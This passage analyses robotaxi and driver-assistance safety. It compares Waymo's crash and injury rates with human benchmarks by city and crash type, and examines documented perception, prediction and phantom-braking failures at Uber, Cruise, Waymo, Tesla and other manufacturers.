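The other error comes from the narratives. The companies write them, and a crash can look minor if the narrative leaves something out. Jang (November 2026) coded the same federal reports again in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and notes that the police were involved in about 16 percent of the crashes that IIHS had classed as not reportable, which would be roughly 90 crashes. If all of them belonged in the count and Waymo had its proportional share, its advantage would shrink from 68 percent to about half. This is close to a worst case, since an officer who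 stops at a minor scrape does not always write a report.

### What the city figures show

The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall, but they disagree about some of the cities.

| Area | Waymo's miles through June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Difference, injury crashes (Waymo's analysis) | Difference, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
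|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | Not covered |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Austin is the only city where IIHS found Waymo doing worse than human drivers. Waymo began limited service there in 2024, the last year of the data, so the result rests on few miles, and one crash more or less would have changed it a lot. It is too uncertain to show that the cars drove badly there at first. Over the 21 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026, its injury crash rate was far below the benchmark.

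San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo drove a great deal there. Part of the gap arises because one column covers only injury crashes and the other includes crashes that only dent a bumper. The benchmarks also differ, because Waymo weights its own toward the streets its cars use most. That weighting should matter most in a dense city. If San Francisco drivers or police record minor crashes less often than those elsewhere, IIHS's human rate for the city would also be too low.

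Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 to 6.71. The gap between Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and its 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles therefore mostly reflects how often people crash in each city, and any error in a city's benchmark directly affects that city's result. The overall conclusion is less sensitive to the benchmark, because Waymo's combined rate would still be about 66 percent lower than Phoenix's benchmark, the lowest of the five.

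### What outside and company analyses each add

Unlike outsiders, Waymo knows where every mile was driven, which makes the weighting by area possible, and can reconstruct each crash from its sensor data. It estimates, for example, that in 41 percent of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. No comparable figure exists for human drivers.

IIHS had no need to show that robotaxis are safe, and its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. But they depended on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash reports. If Waymo overstated its miles, both analyses would be wrong by the same proportion. Waymo publishes a list matching each crash in its results to a federal report number, so outsiders can check that it has not left any out.

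Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't come from Waymo's own crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against the robotaxis with claims against human drivers. Over the first 3.8 million miles, the robotaxis had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that a later study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims leave out most crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi, because that driver's insurer normally pays, so they come closer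 to measuring the crashes that Waymo caused.

These results provide little evidence about other companies' crash rates. IIHS found 70 police-reportable crashes involving other operators' vehicles but could not calculate crash rates for those operators because they publish no mileage.

In an earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crash rates within San Francisco, using mileage that companies had to report to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise's had 58.6 during its pilot and 63.9 once it held a deployment permit. The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and the figures include very minor contacts. Still, Cruise's rate was about four times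 Waymo's, so Waymo's safety record cannot stand for driverless cars in general.

### Crash types

An overall rate hides which crashes a driver avoids. Waymo's researchers first split the figures by type in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 groups. Waymo has since updated the figures, and these are its injury crashes through June 2026:

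| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference | Share of benchmark crashes | Share of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer | 39% | 8% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer | 7% | 1% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer | 7% | 7% |
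| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer | 5% | 13% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer | 4% | 4% |
| Others | 20 | 3 | 85% fewer | 2% | 2% |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 100% | 100% |

The listed types add up to slightly less than the totals, probably because the breakdown omits head-on and backing crashes.

Waymo's vehicles have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers. They had 88 over 271.3 million miles, or 0.32 per million miles, compared with 0.62 for the human benchmark. These crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's, because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is lower by an even larger proportion.

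Front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share of injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, even though Waymo's rate of them is lower. This is because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is much further below the human rate. Its front-to-rear rate is 52 percent of the human rate, and its rate for all injury crashes is 18 percent of the human rate, so the front-to-rear share is 2.9 times as large (52 / 18). Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, and front-to-rear crashes for only 81.

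Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes, but would have had about 30 if these had fallen as steeply as injury crashes overall. Comparing crash types is more useful than looking only at totals, which would suggest no weakness, or only at shares, which would suggest that Waymo has a rear-end problem.

### Why front-to-rear crashes fell least

Most two-car crashes are counted for both drivers, though often only one of them made the mistake that caused the crash. A driver who never made mistakes, but did nothing to avoid other people's, would still be in about half the usual number of two-car crashes. Waymo's 96 percent reduction at intersections is much larger than that, so its cars must also avoid many crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause, for instance by slowing for someone about to run a red light.

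A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, especially when it is waiting at a light with another car in front of it. The 48 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes is close to what would result if Waymo's cars never hit the vehicle ahead but were hit from behind as often as human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often than human-driven cars.

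The second figure shows that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. So although a common complaint is that robotaxis invite rear-end crashes by braking oddly, Waymo's cars don't do this often enough to outweigh their other driving habits. Needless braking may still cause some of the 88 crashes, but we can't tell from the crash counts, which don't record why a car slowed down.

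### Comparing the mix of crashes without mileage

The mix of crash types can be calculated without mileage data, so it is available for every company that files federal reports. Jang used it to compare automated and human crashes across operators. This comparison covers only what crashes tend to look like, not how often they happen.

Making the two sets of crashes comparable is difficult. Jang assembled 3,773 federal filings, merged repeated and updated reports, and removed crashes that were off public roads or did not involve the automation. That left 2,450 distinct incidents from 2021 to 2026. For human drivers, Jang used NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes, restricted to conditions in which automated vehicles operate. That sample ends in 2024, so only 828 of the 2,450 incidents could be compared.

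A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified each crash from the company's narrative, using NHTSA's types for human crashes. Jang applied two separate standards to exclude trivial contacts. One kept crashes with a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other kept crashes that the model judged, from written rules, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang accepted a difference between automated and human crashes only if it appeared under both standards.

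Towing is a poor measure of damage in these crashes. In the full set, 791 crashes ended with only the automated vehicle towed, and 159 with the other vehicle towed, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has only lost a sensor. Jang therefore ran the analysis with and without those tows, and two apparent findings disappeared without them.

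| Crash type | Share among automated crashes divided by share among human crashes | What happened under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | Below 1 every time |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | Below 1 every time |
| Backing | 10.3, counting any tow | No crashes left once only the other vehicle's tow counts |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 2.2, counting any tow | Falls to 0.34 once only the other vehicle's tow counts |

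Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically on a left turn, make up less than half as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human-driver crashes. This fits Waymo's table, where intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. However, the two sources cover mostly the same crashes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Most of the driverless crashes are Waymo's, even when every company is included. Waymo's reports leave the driver field empty when a car is driverless, while Cruise's listed a remote operator. If only reports with an empty field count as driverless, 455 of the 456 crashes are Waymo's. Also counting reports that list a remote operator raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79 percent. The other 121 crashes are too few to describe any other company well.

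The language model agreed with the companies' own coded answers on crash type 74 percent of the time. It tended to count too many single-vehicle crashes, so their true share is probably even lower than the table shows. Jang could not check the turning crashes in the same way, because the coded answers do not say which way each vehicle was heading. Jang instead used the vehicles' recorded movements to calculate an upper limit on the share of turning crashes. This limit was usually below the human share, but exceeded it when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble automated driving conditions more closely. The finding on turning crashes is therefore likely, but less certain than the one on single-vehicle crashes.

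Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure to estimate how often automated vehicles are the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes. If being struck depends mainly on how much a vehicle is on the road, the number of times it is struck can be used in place of the missing mileage. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of strikes to times struck is 1 across all human drivers. For driverless vehicles the ratio was 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times they were struck, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo it was 0.14, with a wider margin of 0 to 0.45.

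Unlike these results, the IIHS figures use mileage. Waymo's cars struck others at 9 percent of the human rate and were struck at 60 percent of it, a ratio of 0.15. Jang warned that the ratio would make automated vehicles look safer than they are if abrupt braking caused others to hit them more often. For Waymo, the ratio seems to have the opposite bias, making its cars look slightly more prone to striking others than they are, because other drivers hit them less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars.

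The recorded points of contact showed the automated vehicle striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model's classifications, based on the operators' narratives, matched in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the ratio. Anyone who classifies these crashes from the companies' descriptions, by hand or by machine, risks the same mistake.

Jang found that driverless crashes caused injuries less often than human ones, partly because many robotaxis had nobody inside to hurt. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that met the severity standard, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. About 52 percent of the driverless crashes involved an empty robotaxi. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the injury rate rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

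Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because its cars sometimes drive empty, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports the same 82 percent reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment as in crashes with an injury.

### An earlier study of 2,100 crashes

Before these analyses, the best-known comparison by type of situation was *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, mainly in California, from 2016 to 2022. Case-control studies come from medicine, where they compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Here the cases were crashes of vehicles with automation, and the controls were crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar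 circumstances.

A study in *Nature Communications* found that automated vehicles were safer than human-driven vehicles in most situations. However, their odds of a crash were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher in turns (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles*, 2024).

The study's data no longer suit most readers' question, which is how driverless cars compare with human drivers. Its 2,100 crashes include vehicles with driver assistance as well as automated driving systems, many of which were being tested with a person ready to take over. A high figure at dusk might reflect a tired commuter relying on a Level 2 system as easily as a weakness in a robotaxi's cameras. The records also differed, since the crashes of these vehicles came from company reports that included very light contact, while those of human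 drivers came from police reports.

Jang found fewer crashes from turning across another vehicle's path, but that result is not directly comparable with the figure of 1.98. Jang looked only at driverless operation, and separated left turns across traffic from other turns, such as pulling out into a road. Robotaxis could have relatively few crashes from left turns across traffic and still have more turning crashes of other kinds.

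The largest objection is that the main data contain only crashes, not miles driven. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding call the frequency of accidents per distance traveled crucial to the analysis. Without it, a high figure for dusk may mean that the vehicles crash more at dusk, drive more at dusk, or crash less at other times.

A self-driving fleet can have a larger share of its crashes at dawn or dusk than human drivers do and still have fewer crashes at those times. For example, over the same distance, with the same amount of driving at dawn and dusk, human drivers might have 1,000 crashes, 40 of them at dawn or dusk, and a hypothetical fleet might have 100, 21 of them at dawn or dusk. Such crashes would make up 21 percent of the fleet's total and 4 percent of the human drivers' total, but the fleet would have about half as many of them.

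## What do self-driving cars fail to see or predict?

A self-driving car can hit an object because its software failed to detect it, labeled it wrongly, or labeled it correctly but mispredicted where it would go. More training images might help the software recognize an unusual trailer, for example, but they won't help if the software recognizes the trailer and wrongly predicts that it will turn off.

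Recall filings and federal investigations describe a few of these failures step by step. Some involved driverless cars, while others involved cars with a human supervisor at the wheel, where both the machine and the supervisor had to fail for the crash to happen.

### Vehicles that cameras lose in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

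NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust obscured the cameras' view. The warning software either missed the problem or reacted only just before the impact, so the driver had little or no time to step in. In the crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

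Nine is probably too low a count, because gaps in Tesla's data and labeling prevented a consistent search for similar crashes.

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the warning software the next day, June 28, 2024. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced a new way of processing camera data that it said eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

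On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case up to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode and for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

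Low sun and dust blind people too, so an attentive person might well have hit some of the same vehicles. But a careful driver who can't see knows it and slows down, whereas FSD could not reliably detect when its view was impaired. NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers did not realize that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

The alleged defect is therefore partly a failure to warn the driver. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it has to recognize that it has lost its view and bring itself to a safe stop. Tesla now operates such cars. It began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The nine crashes involved the supervised system, so they can't show how a Cybercab performs in fog.

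### Labels that kept changing in Tempe

The best-documented classification failure is also the first in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never labeled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

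| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the two paths above | Drove on |
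| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The changing labels led to a crash because of two design rules. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It also based its predictions partly on how each type of object normally moves. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, the software didn't predict that she would enter the car's path until she was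 almost in it.

Even with the right label, Uber's software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road, because it did not assign that goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it kept labeling them as pedestrians for long enough.

If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking, Uber's software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not if it would merely reduce the harm.

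The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 meters per second squared from the moment the software recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller, because this calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force and Uber's limit on how fast they could do so.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but even much worse results would have been better than what happened.

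An attentive driver would probably have avoided the woman hit by Uber's test car. A police officer in the same car, under the same street lighting, could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would give a driver at 45 mph almost five seconds to react. The car's operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing one.

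A self-driving car can track a pedestrian for five seconds as she crosses a road and repeatedly lose the information that she is walking. Human drivers also fail to see pedestrians at night, but they don't make this mistake with someone they are watching.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, turned Volvo's system back on and put a second employee in each car. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the September 2018 version of the software labeled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was an easy test, because engineers had just repaired the software in response to that crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25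 mph.

### A bus that bent and a truck towed sideways

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus made of two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software identified both sections when the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

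The impact was at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, and Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, so its cars had been running the faulty software for about ten weeks. It updated all 300 cars on March 25, two days after the crash, and concluded that the same situation would not cause another crash. Cruise's driving record after the update is short because General Motors closed the company the following year.

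Missy Cummings gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum, in which the model estimated where the back of the bus was from the size of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that had the position right. She presented the crash as an example of "model drift", in which the world changes and a trained model goes out of date. The recall filing is better evidence because it is the company's formal statement to its regulator, and it points to a bad software release rather than new buses. In both accounts, a prediction outweighed what the sensors could measure directly.

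An attentive driver behind that bus would have watched the part directly ahead and braked when it slowed. People rear-end buses too, but usually because they are looking somewhere else.

A similar prediction error led two Waymo cars to hit the same pickup in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward and at an angle along the middle turn lane, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and nobody was hurt.

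According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup stayed at an angle to the truck towing it instead of following directly behind. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". The direction a vehicle points is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but here it was not. Waymo doesn't say which wrong path its software predicted.

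Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. It filed the recall, covering 444 vehicles, in February. An attentive driver who had never seen a truck towed like that would still have kept clear of it, because that does not require predicting exactly how it will move. A person who had scraped the truck would also be unlikely to do so again minutes later, but the second Waymo car was running the same software as the first, unchanged since the first collision.

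Prediction can also fail in ordinary traffic. Cummings recounted that in June 2022, a Cruise car turning left stopped in the middle of an intersection because it had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

### Chains, gates and a pole

Some objects pass through every step of the car's processing and the car still hits them. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 known collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, and no one was hurt. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions after opening an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo reported the other nine to the agency.

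Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to the detection. It doesn't separate the collisions by cause. A thin chain returns little light to a lidar and fills few pixels in a camera image, so the software may have failed to detect some of the chains, but that can't explain a collision with a solid gate in good light.

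Waymo released the fix in November 2024 and had installed it on the whole fleet by December 26. The recall, for 1,212 vehicles, followed in May 2025. Waymo said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but they have not stopped entirely. In July 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car had evidently detected the barrier, since it stopped. One minor collision is little evidence of how often they still happen, but it suggests that the remaining problem is partly in how the cars respond to barriers they have detected.

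A clearer example of the response problem came on May 21, 2024, eight days after NHTSA opened its investigation, when an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together. The pole stood inside the road's boundaries with no hard edge marked around it on the map, it was in the car's intended path, nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away, and the software had given it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Cars need something like this score so that they don't stop for every leaf and paper bag. Waymo changed the software and the map in 672 vehicles.

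NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had gathered 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). The agency wrote that some of the cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" (quoted in Investing.com, *Waymo self-driving vehicle investigation closed by NHTSA*, 2025). That is fair for a gate or a pole, but a chain across a dark driveway is harder to see, and people hit those too.

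Self-driving cars have also mishandled floodwater, another rare situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. The first known incident, on April 20, 2026, involved an empty car, and the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. This failure looks less bad next to human driving, since attentive people also misjudge the depth of floodwater and drive into it every year.

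### Why rare situations are hard for learned systems

Each kind of unusual event is rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet encounters one fairly often. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet would encounter one about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles, about what Waymo had driven without a driver when it filed the towed-truck recall, the fleet would still not have encountered about 370 of the kinds, because the chance of not encountering any given kind over that distance is 37 percent.

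More driving exposes a fleet to rare situations, but slowly. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo had covered by June 2026, a fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 27 times. If another 1,000 kinds of situation each occur only once in a billion miles, it would still have missed about three quarters of them. A single encounter also provides little training data, because it shows the object from only a few angles and in one kind of light. Developers add staged tests and simulations, but only for the situations they think of.

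A classifier can also report high confidence in a label for an object that fits none of its categories. A common type of classifier gives each category a raw score and converts the scores to percentages that add up to 100. It does this by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If an object scores 2 as a vehicle, 0 as a bicycle and −1 as a pedestrian, the software reports a vehicle with 84 percent confidence. An object that resembles none of the three might score −4, −6 and −7, and the software would again report a vehicle with 84 percent confidence, because only the gaps between the scores affect the percentages. The percentage measures how much better one label fits than the others, so it doesn't show that all three fit poorly.

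Uber's system had a category for unknown objects, which is the obvious fix, but its designers gave those objects no expected behavior. So when the system labeled the woman in Tempe as unknown, it treated her as standing still.

Cummings argued in 2023 that such models cannot judge whether their own estimates are good enough to act on. That is too strong for today's robotaxis, which can ask a remote worker about a confusing scene, as the Waymo car behind the Austin school bus did. But a car asks only when its software flags the scene as doubtful, so it does not ask when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

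Because real failures are so rare, researchers also create them on purpose. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) corrupted the description of the scene that the perception system passes to the planning software, leaving the sensors alone. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection with no traffic lights, 8,695 of them normal and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error.

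In a study of one type of intersection, missed objects, blind areas, delayed information and a drift in the angle at which objects appeared all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Detecting objects that did not exist raised the odds too. A linear drift in the position of objects brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The study can't show how often a real car makes any of these errors.

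## Why do self-driving cars brake or stop without good reason?

Uber's one-second pause guarded against false alarms, in which a car reacts to a hazard that isn't there. But the hazard in Tempe was real, and a car going 44 mph travels about 65 feet in one second. Anyone who designs a braking system has to weigh braking for hazards that don't exist against braking too late for real ones.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

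The software estimates how likely a collision is and brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the car misses fewer real hazards but brakes more often for shadows and plastic bags.

Because real emergencies are rare, even a very accurate system can make mostly needless hard stops. Suppose a car travels at 30 mph and checks the scene ten times a second. It makes 1,200 checks per mile, or 12 million over 10,000 miles. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes hard for no reason about 12 times over that distance. If it also brakes for one real emergency, 12 of its 13 hard stops are needless, even though 99.9999 percent of its checks were correct.

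The next table extends the example to a million miles, with 100 real emergencies and three possible thresholds. The miss rates are invented.

| Threshold | False alarms | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Share of hard braking that is needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 99 | 1 | 92% |
| Medium | 120 | 95 | 5 | 56% |
| High | 12 | 80 | 20 | 13% |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold prevents four misses and adds 1,080 needless stops, so it reduces total harm only if a miss does more than 270 times as much harm as a needless stop. That may well be true on a city street, where a miss may involve a pedestrian and the cars behind are moving slowly. On a highway with a truck close behind, a needless stop is far more dangerous, and a higher threshold makes more sense. A high share of needless braking therefore does not prove that the engineering is bad.

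Engineers can also require a hazard to appear in several checks in a row. Requiring three delays braking by two tenths of a second, or about 9 feet at 30 mph, and removes most random glitches. It does little to prevent braking for a shadow, which is still there at the next check.

The trade-off is strict only while the sensors and software stay the same. Better information reduces both errors, and worse information can increase both.

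### Phantom braking with a driver at the wheel

When a car slows, often hard, for a hazard that doesn't exist, drivers call it phantom braking. The largest public record of it concerns Tesla. In February 2022, after complaints had risen from 99 to 314 in about six weeks, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The fault arose only while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on.

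NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026 without a recall. By then it had 25,900 incidents on file, mostly from Tesla's records, and had identified no collisions, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

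Tesla's move away from radar may have made both needless braking and crashes in glare and fog more common. A camera may mistake a shadow for a solid object, but a shadow returns no radar echo, so radar can help to rule it out. Some of Tesla's data fits this explanation, and the crashes in glare and fog came after the change, but the evidence doesn't prove that dropping radar caused either problem.

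Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked without good reason, but less news coverage alone is unlikely to explain so steep a fall.

Following distance helps explain why nobody crashed. If a car at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind doesn't react, the gap shrinks by about 22 feet. A driver following one second behind has about 95 feet. But Tesla's drivers cut many of these events short, and a robotaxi has nobody aboard who can press the accelerator. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard" when it closed the case, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

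Most other cases concern automatic emergency braking, which stays on while a person drives.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | NHTSA moved to a deeper stage in April 2024; Honda offered an update for some cars in July 2026 |
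| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Hyundai issued a recall in May 2026 |
| Daimler heavy trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | NHTSA moved to a deeper stage in October 2025 |

Crashes appear in 7 percent of the Daimler reports, about 1 to 2 percent of Honda's and Hyundai's, and none of Tesla's. These shares mostly can't be compared, because owners who crashed are more likely to complain than owners who were only startled, and manufacturers differ in how many minor events they log.

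The Honda figures come from Carrier Management (2024), which describes all 2,876 reports as complaints to NHTSA. NHTSA had received 1,294, and the larger total appears to include Honda's records with duplicates removed. There were 93 reports of injury. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits, while NHTSA noted that many owners said dealers had told them the braking was normal.

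In July 2026 Honda offered new software for some of these cars as a "product update" rather than a recall. Honda's recalls manager told dealers in *Product Update* (Blank, 2026) that because of programming issues "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur". A week later the revised bulletin, also titled *Product Update* (American Honda, 2026), said the software was meant to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows.

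In January 2025, NHTSA moved a separate investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports to a deeper stage, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). The investigation involved three alleged crashes and two alleged injuries, and *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) listed it as pending that December.

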